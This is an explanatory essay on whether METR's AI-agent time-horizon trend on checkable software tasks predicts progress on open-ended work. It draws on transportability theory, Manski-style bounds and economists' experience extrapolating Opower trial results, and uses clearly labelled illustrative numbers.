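# Whether AI time-horizon trends on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work

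## What a time horizon measures, and what a forecast about real work adds

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task on its own in many steps. Since March 2025, the best-known measure of agents' progress has been the time horizon, developed by METR, a research non-profit. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a professional two hours. On METR's tasks, which come mostly from software work, the longest horizon has grown from two seconds in 2019 to 27 hours in late 2026.

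Forecasters extend this trend to estimate when agents will carry out whole research projects, or most of the work of an AI company. A program can quickly check whether an agent succeeded at the tasks behind the trend, but it often can't do this for such work. For example, no program can decide whether a research direction deserved a year of someone's time. A forecast about real work therefore adds to the measured trend the assumption that progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that a program can't check. How large an assumption this is depends on how METR measures time horizons.

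### From timed people to a fitted curve

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR assembled 170 tasks that take a person between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed more than 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time instead.

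A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein said that a competent person's failure is also evidence of difficulty, but he thought that using it well would take many more attempts per task.

Agents then try the same tasks, about eight times each, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt. Some tasks yield a grade on a continuous scale. For these, METR sets a pass mark at the level human workers reached, so that every attempt ends as a success or a failure. The last step relates success to task length with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve common in psychological testing:

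$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $P$ is the agent's chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $h$ and $b$ are numbers that METR fits for each agent. When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction $t/h$ is 1 and $P$ is one half whatever the value of $b$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The exponent $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The change in log-odds depends on the ratio of the task times, so going from one hour to two lowers an agent's log-odds of success as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

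Take an agent with $h$ = 10 hours and $b$ = 0.7. To find its 80% horizon, set $P$ to 0.8. Then $(t/h)^{0.7}$ must equal 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter, and

$$t = 10 \times (1/4)^{1/0.7} \approx 1.4 \text{ hours.}$$

On a task that takes a person 40 hours, the same curve gives this agent a 27% chance. So an agent with a "ten-hour horizon" will sometimes finish a week's work, but will still fail one time in five on tasks that take a person just under an hour and a half. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is somewhat wider in this example than in the 2025 paper, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In that paper, the two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days. This is possible because doubling $h$ in the formula doubles the horizon at every success rate, as long as $b$ stays the same.

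Extrapolating the curve much further than that would be a mistake. It puts the example agent's 99% horizon at about 50 seconds, but METR publishes no 99% horizons because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR (2026) also explains that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and that the logistic curve fits those failures poorly.

An agent has a time horizon only relative to a particular distribution of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the agent's average success rate, over tasks of that length from that distribution, crosses one half.

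The average can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a firm's two-hour tasks all resembled the ones GPT-5 failed every time, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have a success rate near zero on them.

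### The trend from 2025 to late 2026

METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the time the best horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimate this doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, the earliest of those models, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes.

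In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 barely changed. For models from 2023 onwards it fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the enlarged one, and for models from 2024 onwards it fell from 109 to 89. According to METR, this is because the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Individual models' horizons changed more than the trend did, with GPT-5's rising by 55% and one GPT-4 version's falling by 57%. The lengths of the longest tasks were also weakly supported, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

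Models soon outgrew that suite too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon of any model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative, while noting that the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

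The current figures come from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, half that in the 2025 paper. However, the January suite already implied a doubling time of about three months for models from 2024 onwards, which weakens the case that progress sped up during 2026. METR's estimates range from three to seven months, depending on the tasks and the starting year, and all of them concern checkable tasks.

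METR trusts the slope of the time-horizon trend more than its level. Kwa and colleagues explain that if a suite's tasks happen to be easy for their length, all the models' horizons come out too high together, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. An outside reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports this. It found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 but doubling times by less than 10%.

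### What METR says the number does not mean

The hours in a time horizon are the time a person would need for the task. The most common misreading is that they are the time an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several drafts. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them. In a long task, as METR uses the term, each step depends on what the earlier steps revealed, as when every repair to a complex system exposes a new fault.

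METR also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean agents can do any job made up of eight-hour days. Its tasks cover a few technical fields, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs involve other people and have goals that no algorithm can score.

A time horizon also depends on whose hours are counted. METR's human workers start out knowing nothing about the project, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. On a small set of METR's own software repairs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict. If those ratios held generally, a ten-hour horizon in newcomers' time would be between 33 minutes and two hours in insiders' time. Switching to insiders'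 time shortens the horizon, but it leaves the rate of improvement unchanged only if the ratio is the same for short and long tasks. If insiders' advantage grows with task length, as seems plausible for work that relies on months of accumulated context, horizons in insiders' time would also double more slowly.

### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

A checkable task is one that can be scored quickly, either by a program or against a fixed answer. Much of the literature calls such tasks "verifiable". Open-ended work, also called "unverifiable" or "hard to score", is work whose quality takes expert judgment to assess or becomes clear only much later. Tasks range between these two extremes. Fixing a failing program that has a complete set of tests is near the checkable end, and choosing what a laboratory should study next is near the open-ended end. Most software work falls in between, because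 tests can show that a new feature runs but not whether the code is clear enough for colleagues to maintain.

Rein gave three reasons why METR's task suite focuses on software. METR worries most about risks that arise through software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, developers put much of their effort into those fields, and the outputs are easier to verify. Rein observed that it is really hard to write a program that recognises good fiction. The third reason matters most for forecasts because it means METR chose tasks partly for how easy they are to check.

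Open-ended work can be hard to judge, slow to judge or poorly specified, and discussions of it tend to run these difficulties together even though they can occur separately. Competent readers may disagree about how good a philosophical essay is, even if it answers a precise question and takes 20 minutes to read. A forecast of next year's inflation is easy to check, but not until next year. A manager's request to "improve the sign-up page" is poorly specified if the manager hasn't said what is wrong with it. Once the manager explains that too many visitors abandon the form at the second step, a short trial that counts how many do so may settle whether a new page is better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the choice of a research direction as an example of work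 whose success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Choosing a research direction involves all three difficulties, which is perhaps why it comes up so often.

Work can be hard to judge, slow to judge or poorly specified. Progress could be quick on one of these kinds and slow on another, so evidence about, say, essay grading does not automatically apply to vague requests. Hard-to-judge work requires good graders, and a low score may reflect their taste as much as the agent's ability. Slow-to-judge work may be easy to grade, but the results arrive after the agent is obsolete. A poorly specified task tests the ability to find out what the other person wants, which METR's suite mostly leaves out.

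How open-ended a task is differs from how long it takes. One task in METR's suite, speeding up a program, takes eight hours to do and far less time to check, while one line of advice to a patient may take ten years to prove right or wrong. A longer time horizon on checkable tasks therefore means only that agents can do longer tasks of that kind, and doesn't bring them any closer to doing open-ended ones.

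### Transfer of level and transfer of trend

A forecaster who applies METR's chart to research or management may be making either of two claims. Transfer of level means that an agent's time horizon is about the same on open-ended work as on the benchmark. Transfer of trend means that the horizon doubles about as fast on open-ended work as on the benchmark, whatever its level. If the horizon is $H$ on the benchmark and $kH$ on open-ended work, transfer of level requires $k$ to be close to 1, while transfer of trend requires only that $k$ stay constant over time, even if it is a tenth or a hundredth.

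A constant gap between horizons on the benchmark and on open-ended work delays a forecast by a fixed amount, equal to the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed to close the gap. If horizons on open-ended work are a tenth of those on the benchmark, closing the gap takes about 3.3 doublings, or one year at 3.6 months each. If horizons on open-ended work also grow more slowly, the delay increases the further ahead one looks. The table starts from a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 and counts the months until the horizon on open-ended work reaches a working month (167 hours, the figure Kwa and colleagues use) or a working year (about 2,000 hours). The assumptions about open-ended work are illustrative.

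| Assumption about open-ended work | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Same level, same doubling time (3.6 months) | 9 | 22 |
| One tenth of the level, same doubling time | 21 | 34 |
| Same level, doubling time twice as long (7.2 months) | 19 | 45 |

The tenfold gap in level adds 12 months in both columns, while halving the speed adds 10 months in the first and 23 in the second. For a distant milestone, then, an error about the trend matters more than an error about the level. A forecaster who has one trustworthy measurement of agents' level on open-ended work needs only the growth rate from the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues make a similar argument for software, writing that even if their horizons are ten times too long, the trend still leads within a decade to agents that do a large fraction of the software tasks that now take people days or weeks.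 But an employer deciding what to delegate this month needs to know the agents' current level, and the trend hardly matters.

Critics of these forecasts do not always dispute the same claim. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks but improve on them about as fast, which is evidence against the level carrying over and mild evidence that the trend does. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks neither carries over. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues from company data that agents' horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is widening. In the notation above, $k$ would be well below 1 and falling.

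$k$ might fall because of how developers train models. They have driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, which reinforces the attempts an automatic check marks as correct. This method is harder to apply where no such check exists, so the training that lengthens horizons on the benchmark might do less for open-ended work. On the other hand, skills such as planning and recovering from mistakes could be useful in both. Even a careful comparison of the two kinds of work on a single date can't show whether $k$ will fall, because it yields only one value, and a forecast depends on whether $k$ keeps that value over several doublings.

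## The conditions under which a result can be carried to a new setting

Medical researchers and economists face a similar problem when they ask whether a trial in one place predicts what would happen in another, and they rarely state what would have to be true for it to do so. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) reviewed the causal studies that the *American Political Science Review* published from 2015 to 2019. Only 11% of the experimental studies and 13% of the observational ones formally analysed in their main text whether the result would hold elsewhere, and none discussed the conditions that would make such an extrapolation credible.

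Transportability theory, which the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed in the early 2010s, sets out the conditions under which a result can be carried to a new setting. In *External Validity* (2014), they observe that researchers list many "threats" to carrying a result over but seldom state the assumptions that would justify doing so, because an explicit assumption attracts criticism. Researchers therefore "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Similarly, in the debate about time horizons, it is easier to list ways in which real work differs from a benchmark than to say which of them would change a forecast.

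### Causal diagrams and selection nodes

A causal diagram shows variables as points, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Leaving out an arrow is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. In Pearl and Bareinboim's main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment $x$ on an outcome $y$ for each age group $z$. Arrows run from age to treatment, because older people seek treatment more often, and from age to outcome. The researchers want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average.

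The theory distinguishes two probabilities that ordinary notation does not. $P(y|x)$ is how often the outcome occurs among people who happen to take the treatment, and $P(y|do(x))$ is how often it would occur if everyone received it. They differ if, for example, sicker people are more likely to seek treatment. A randomised trial measures $P(y|do(x))$. METR's tests are similar, because METR chooses the tasks and gives them to every agent. Company records are closer to $P(y|x)$, because staff may delegate mainly the tasks they expect an agent to finish.

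To compare two settings, Pearl and Bareinboim add selection nodes, drawn as squares, that point at each variable whose causes may work differently in the two settings. In the example, a selection node points at age but none points at the outcome, which amounts to a strong claim that the treatment works equally well on a 60-year-old in either city.

A selection node marks a variable whose mechanism may differ between two settings. A researcher who put one on every variable would be assuming that the settings share no mechanism, so a trial in one would provide no evidence about the other. The objection that real work is simply different from a benchmark has the same problem. Taken literally, it implies that an agent's rise from two-second tasks to 27-hour tasks is no evidence about office work. Few critics believe that, so they need to specify what differs.

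### The transport formula

In New York, as anywhere, the overall success rate of the treatment is the average of its success rates in each age group, weighted by the size of the group. With an asterisk for quantities in the target setting,

$$P^*(y|do(x)) = \sum_z P^*(y|do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

This is ordinary probability, and it holds for any feature $z$ that the treatment does not affect. But nobody has run a trial in New York, so the age-specific success rates on the right-hand side are unknown. The transport formula puts the Los Angeles rates in their place:

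$$P^*(y|do(x)) = \sum_z P(y|do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The two lines differ by one asterisk. Removing it is valid if, once we know a person's treatment and age, learning which city they live in would not change the predicted outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of features that meets this condition S-admissible. In a diagram, this means the features block every path from a selection node to the outcome after the arrows into the treatment are removed.

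Demographers have reweighted averages in this way for over a century. In *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that statisticians already had regression models with interactions, multilevel models and poststratification (reweighting by subgroup). The theory adds a test for which features to reweight by.

Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and found that it differs between the cities. Proficiency doesn't affect how the treatment works, but it is correlated with age, which does. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by proficiency would introduce an error. If proficiency differs because New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data could look identical in both cases, so choosing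 the right formula requires outside knowledge about how people acquire language.

Task length plays much the same role in METR's chart as language proficiency does in this example. When an agent fails a task that would take a person eight hours, the cause is whatever fills those hours, such as long chains of dependent steps or information that is hard to find, rather than the length itself. An eight-hour benchmark task may be all programming, while an eight-hour task at a firm may be two hours of programming and six of finding out what colleagues want. Matching tasks by length would then compare unlike tasks, just as matching patients by proficiency compares people of different ages. This is mainly a problem for carrying over the level of the time horizon. Its rate of improvement could still carry over if work tasks differed from benchmark tasks in the same way for short and long tasks.

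### A worked example

To apply the formula to agents, let the benchmark be the source setting and open-ended work the target. Let $x$ be the agent, $y$ success, and $z$ the features of a task. Suppose for simplicity that the only feature that matters is how soon the agent can see whether a step worked. An agent fixing a program with a fast test suite gets feedback within seconds, while one improving a model whose training runs each take a day waits much longer, even if a program can score the final result.

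Say an agent succeeds on 80% of fast-feedback tasks and 30% of slow-feedback tasks. If 90% of the benchmark's tasks give fast feedback, the agent scores

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$$

At work, only 30% of tasks give fast feedback, so the transport formula predicts

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.45$$

The agent is equally good at each kind of task in both places, and the 30-point drop comes entirely from the mix.

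A forecaster who sees only the benchmark score of 0.75 can't make this correction. A second agent might succeed on 78% of fast-feedback tasks and 48% of slow-feedback ones, which would also give it 0.75 on the benchmark but 0.57 at work. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) makes the general point that an average can erase distinctions a later prediction needs. An average can also mislead about improvement. If a new version of the first agent rises from 80% to 85% on fast-feedback tasks and gains nothing on the others, its benchmark score rises by 4.5 points but its success rate at work rises by only 1.5 points.

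The formula also requires the mix of tasks people do at work, and no one has comprehensively surveyed open-ended work. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cautions that writing down a probability distribution over future uses does not show that real use will follow it. The 30/70 split here is made up, and a real forecast would require sampling tasks from the firm or profession it covers.

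Now suppose that slow-feedback tasks at work have a further difficulty. The agent lacks context that colleagues carry in their heads, such as why a client rejected last year's design, and this lowers its success on them from 30% to 10%. The true rate at work is then

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$$

In the diagram, missing context is a selection node pointing at success, and the formula assumes there is no such node. Reweighting can't reveal the error because it changes only how much each kind of task counts, not the benchmark's 30% success rate on slow-feedback tasks. More benchmark runs would measure that rate more precisely, but the forecast would be just as wrong. A small sample from the target setting would reveal the error. On 50 slow-feedback tasks at work, we would expect about 15 successes at the benchmark rate but about five at the true rate.

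The forecaster could instead add missing context to the list of features and reweight by that too. This works only if some benchmark tasks also leave out context. If METR gives agents full instructions every time, there is no measured success rate for tasks with missing context to put in the formula.

### Tasks the benchmark does not contain

Overlap is the condition that the studied setting contains every kind of case found in the target setting. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, gives the example of a trial of cash grants in Uganda, where everyone in the trial had filled in a grant application and passed a screening, but the wider population included people without the initiative to apply. Even a perfect measure of initiative would not help, because the trial has no results for people who lack it. Huang considers missing overlap potentially more damaging than an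 unmeasured feature because neither later adjustment nor more data on people's characteristics can fix it.

*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) notes that researchers can't adjust for a feature that separates the study from the target, such as hospital type when they carry results from teaching hospitals to community clinics. Checkability raises this problem in an extreme form because it separates the tasks studied from open-ended work.

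Under the rule in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, "checkable" can't be one of the features $z$, because every benchmark task is checkable and open-ended work, by definition, is not. A forecaster has to look for features that occur in both settings, such as slow feedback or vague instructions, and hope that they account for whatever makes open-ended work harder for agents. If agents fail because the work lacks a check, no benchmark of checkable tasks can measure how much this lowers their performance.

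*Transportability without positivity* (2023) describes two common ways of coping when a study doesn't cover every kind of case in the target setting. One is to restrict the target to the cases the study does cover. For AI agents, this yields a sound forecast about checkable work, but not about open-ended work. The other is to leave the feature that lacks overlap out of the adjustment, which is safe only if that feature hardly affects the result.

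A more cautious option is to calculate the range of success rates consistent with the data. In the worked example, suppose the benchmark has no slow-feedback tasks. The fast-feedback tasks contribute 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the success rate at work. The AI could fail or succeed at all of the other 70% of tasks, so the true rate lies between 0.24 and 0.94. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) shows that for an outcome between 0 and 1, the width of the range equals the share of unobserved cases, here 0.70, and that a larger sample of the same kind does not narrow it.

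Assumptions do narrow it:

| Assumption about slow-feedback tasks | Success rate at work |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 to 0.94 |
| The agent does no better on them than on fast-feedback tasks | 0.24 to 0.80 |
| It also does at least half as well on them | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| It does equally well on both | 0.80 |

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. If the true rate is 0.31, as in the case of missing context, the last two rows exclude it. A forecaster who applies the benchmark rate to all work makes the assumption in the last row, and is wrong by 0.49. That error is the share of tasks omitted (0.7) multiplied by the difference in success rate between the included and omitted tasks (also 0.7 here). Huang breaks down the error in an estimated treatment effect in a similar way. Leaving tasks out of a benchmark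 therefore causes little error if those tasks are rare, or if agents handle them about as well as the rest.

### Four assumptions behind the forecast

Using a benchmark trend to make a forecast about open-ended work requires four assumptions, three for the transport formula and a fourth to extend its result over time.

- Overlap: the benchmark contains every kind of task in the forecast. Otherwise the formula has no success rate for some values of $z$.
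- Same success given the same features: an agent is as likely to succeed on a task at work as on a benchmark task with the same features. This is what permits the removal of the asterisk.
- Same meaning of the score: $y$ stands for the same thing in both settings, so that work which passes the benchmark's check is also work that an employer would count as done.
- Stable gap over time: whatever difference remains between horizons on the benchmark and on open-ended work keeps the same ratio as agents improve.

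The first three conditions together support carrying over the level of the time horizon. Carrying over its trend requires only that the gap be stable, so the other conditions can fail as long as their combined effect on the horizon stays in proportion to it.

The formula writes $y$ on both sides, which makes it easy to overlook what the score means. An automatic check is often a surrogate outcome, a quick measure used in place of the one that matters. If clients would accept only two thirds of the work that passes the check, the predicted 0.45 becomes 0.30, even with perfect overlap and no missing context. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports a disconnect between benchmark scores and usefulness across 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law, and argues that evaluators should measure whether people become better at achieving their goals over time. Such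 cases are evidence about the level of performance, but they don't show how common the problem is or whether it is shrinking.

Egami and Hartman make a similar division in the social sciences. They ask whether a result would hold for other populations, outcomes and contexts, including other dates, and for other versions of the treatment. The four assumptions take this last condition for granted. For agents, it means that the deployed system is the one METR tested, with the same tools and the same budget for each task. An employer who buys a cheaper configuration has changed $x$, and the benchmark result may not apply even to identical tasks.

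Separate evidence for each assumption may not support the forecast as a whole. Reynolds argues that two well-supported inferences form a chain only if the second starts from the conclusion of the first. One study might show that benchmark scores predict performance on legal questions when the relevant texts are supplied, and another that lawyers catch most errors in memos drafted by a research tool. Both concern AI and legal work, but the first result can't be used to predict anything about the memos in the second study. In a real case Reynolds gives, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, and a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

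When studies measure the same quantity, their imprecise results can be combined into a more precise one. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose data place their patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Imprecise studies of agents on open-ended work could narrow a forecast in the same way, provided they cover comparable agents, tasks and standards of success.

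### From one date to a trend

The transport formula gives a success rate. To get a horizon from it, a forecaster applies the formula separately to tasks of each length and finds the length at which the predicted rate crosses one half. Suppose the horizons for fast-feedback and slow-feedback tasks both double every 3.6 months. If the mix of the two is the same at every length, the horizon for the mixture also doubles every 3.6 months, whatever the proportions. In that case, a benchmark whose mix differs from that of the target work still gives the correct doubling time, even though it gives the wrong horizon at any given date.

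However, the mix of fast-feedback and slow-feedback tasks probably changes with task length. An hour's work can often be checked within the hour, whereas a year-long project may contain decisions whose results are known only at the end. If short tasks mostly give fast feedback and long tasks mostly don't, the horizon for real work will shift from the fast-feedback trend to the slow-feedback trend as agents take on longer tasks. If horizons on slow-feedback tasks are an eighth of those on fast-feedback tasks, a complete shift would cancel out three doublings. Progress on real work would look slower during the shift, even if agents were improving equally fast on both kinds of task.

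A stable eightfold gap is three doublings, so at 3.6 months each it delays any given horizon by 10.8 months. Now suppose that horizons on open-ended work double every seven months instead. In two years the benchmark horizon doubles 24/3.6 ≈ 6.7 times and the horizon on open-ended work 24/7 ≈ 3.4 times. The gap grows by a factor of

$$2^{6.67 - 3.43} \approx 9.4$$

and an eightfold gap becomes about 75-fold.

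METR's benchmark horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and the eightfold gap imply a horizon of 3.4 hours on open-ended work. Two years later, the benchmark horizon would be about 2,700 hours, more than a working year. The horizon on open-ended work would be about 340 hours (roughly two working months) if the gap stayed the same, or about 36 hours (roughly one working week) if the gap widened because that horizon doubled only every seven months. Seven months is the doubling time that METR first reported for checkable tasks, in 2025. The gap could therefore widen this much even if agents improved on open-ended work as fast as they once did on the benchmark.

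Economists rely on a similar assumption when they compare how two groups change after a policy reaches only one of them. They assume that the groups would have changed in parallel without the policy, an assumption Manski calls questionable. Whether two trends are parallel also depends on the scale. For example, on the logistic curve with a steepness of 0.7, an agent with a 27-hour horizon on the benchmark and an eighth of that on open-ended work succeeds on eight-hour tasks 70% of the time on the benchmark and 35% of the time on open-ended work. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the rates a year later are 92% and 73%. The gap in success rates has fallen from 35 points to 19 while the gap in horizons is still eightfold, so converging success rates don't show that horizons are converging.

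Detecting a widening gap takes time as well. In the seven-month scenario, an eightfold gap grows to 14-fold in six months. The upper end of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 times the lower end, so a comparison of two agents released six months apart could easily miss the change. Testing several agents over a longer period, with the same open-ended tasks and grading standards, would give a much better estimate.

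Egami and Hartman distinguish carrying over the size of an effect from carrying over only its direction, which takes weaker assumptions. For AI agents, the claim about direction is that they get better at open-ended work as they get better at the benchmark. That would be enough to reject the view that benchmark progress is irrelevant to real work, but not to predict when agents will reach a given level of ability at it.

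### Where the causal knowledge comes from

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright accept the mathematics but doubt how useful it is. In *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018), they recommend Pearl and Bareinboim's work "albeit with caveats". The theorems establish which facts must hold for a result to carry over, but the grounds for believing those facts have to come from theory and many kinds of other evidence. Knowing only some of the ways in which two settings differ is not enough, because a researcher who leaves out a selection node is claiming that a mechanism is the same in both settings and needs a reason to think so.

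Deaton and Cartwright also point out that the framework excludes causes that act on each other simultaneously, as supply, demand and price do. Agent adoption could involve a similar loop. Once agents are good at fast-feedback tasks, firms have a reason to reorganise projects so that more of the work gives fast feedback. This would make agents more useful and encourage further reorganisation. A forecast that held the 30/70 mix fixed would then be too pessimistic.

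Pearl had defended the theory in an exchange about an earlier article of theirs. In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), Pearl argues that causal inference should aim to rest its conclusions on assumptions that others can scrutinise. On this view, needing outside knowledge is not a defect of the diagrams, because every method needs it. Pearl quotes Cartwright's own slogan, "No causes in, no causes out". *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), also by Bareinboim and Pearl, offers a mathematical argument too. It provides a procedure for deciding whether a given diagram allows a result to carry over. The procedure is complete, meaning that if it finds no formula, no other method can find one without adding assumptions. Some of these added assumptions are modest, like the one in the table above that agents do no better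 on slow-feedback tasks.

Pearl adds that researchers may know much more about how a study recruited its participants than about why patients choose a treatment, since they partly control the recruitment. For AI agents, this helps only with task selection, because METR knows how it chose its tasks and could add ones with slow feedback. But METR does not control what makes agents fail inside a firm, and the assumption that agents succeed equally often on tasks with the same features depends on those causes. Deaton and Cartwright's objection therefore applies to forecasts about open-ended work, which still need evidence about what causes failure.

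The diagrams do help show which evidence to collect. Two critics might both expect the agent in the worked example to succeed on 31% of tasks at work instead of the predicted 45%. The first blames missing context, while the second thinks the agent will pass the automatic check as often as predicted but clients will reject about three in ten of the results that pass. The first would draw a selection node pointing at success, while the second denies that the score means the same thing in both settings. A firm could test which critic is right by giving the agent the missing context. The success rate should rise to about 45% if the first is right and stay near 31% if the second is.

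## What economists found when trial results were moved or scaled up

Economists can check an extrapolation in a way that AI forecasters mostly can't yet. In a few cases, organisations have run the same programme at dozens of sites and measured the same outcome at each, so an economist can predict one site's result from the others and compare the prediction with what happened. The errors economists found are nearly all evidence about how large an effect is in a new place. They are much weaker evidence about rates of improvement, because the programmes were mostly not improving.

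### Early sites and later sites

The US company Opower mails households a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and suggests ways to use less. Leaving a random group of customers off a mailing list is easy, so almost every utility that bought the programme ran it as a randomised trial. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) collected 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities, and asked how well the results of the first ten would have predicted those of the other 101.

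Forecasts based on the first ten sites overestimated the savings at later ones, even though the first ten included more than 500,000 households around the country and Allcott had data on features such as income, heating and house size. At those ten sites, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% on average. Allcott adjusted this figure for differences between early and later households, using regression and a reweighting similar to the transport formula. The regression predicted savings of 1.92% at the later sites and the reweighting predicted 1.67%, but the actual average was 1.26%. In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

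The regression made the forecast worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes, and they made up 36% of homes at the later sites but 12% at the early ones. So the regression raised the predicted savings, while the true savings were lower. Across the 101 later sites, predicted and actual savings were uncorrelated.

The early households also had higher incomes and were less likely to rent. Both methods adjusted for the recorded household features that clearly affected savings, yet the predictions were still too high. Neither method adjusted for differences between the utilities. Of the 101 later sites, 61 fell outside the range of the first ten on characteristics such as size, ownership and their customers' politics, and the predictions for those 61 had larger errors. A forecaster could make the same mistake with AI agents by matching work tasks to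 benchmark tasks on length and programming language, without noticing that half of the firm's requirements are not written down.

Allcott calls the underlying problem site selection bias, which occurs when a site's chance of adopting or evaluating a programme is related to how well the programme works there. Utilities often began with heavy users, who had more electricity to save, and each further group of customers at the same utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. Utilities with richer and more environmentalist customers also signed up sooner, and those customers responded more to the letters. Little of this selection between utilities was deliberate, because at the start neither Opower nor the utilities knew whether the programme would work at scale, let alone where it would work best.

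METR's choice of tasks resembles this selection. METR needs tasks that a program can score, and agents may do better on such tasks, even though METR did not pick them for that reason. The tasks usually have clear goals, because whoever writes the scoring program has to decide exactly what counts as success. Developers can also train models on similar tasks. Both would make horizons longer on the benchmark than on work in general.

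Selection can also work in the other direction. Investor-owned utilities had smaller savings and were slow to join, but they later became more common among Opower's partners than among US utilities as a whole. Based on ownership alone, the later sample would understate the national effect. Similarly, METR's pass marks could be stricter than the standard a busy client applies, which would make horizons on the benchmark too short. The resemblance to site selection is a reason to expect the level of benchmark horizons to differ from that on open-ended work, and probably to overstate what agents can do there, but it doesn't show by how much.

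Adding more early sites improved predictions only slowly. Allcott predicted the average result across all 111 sites from the sites that had started first, and from random samples of the same size. The random samples gave better predictions until the early group included all but the last 10 to 30 sites. Adjusting for the characteristics of utilities was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. For AI agents, this suggests that a firm could learn more from a few dozen tasks drawn at random from its actual work than from a much larger set of benchmark tasks.

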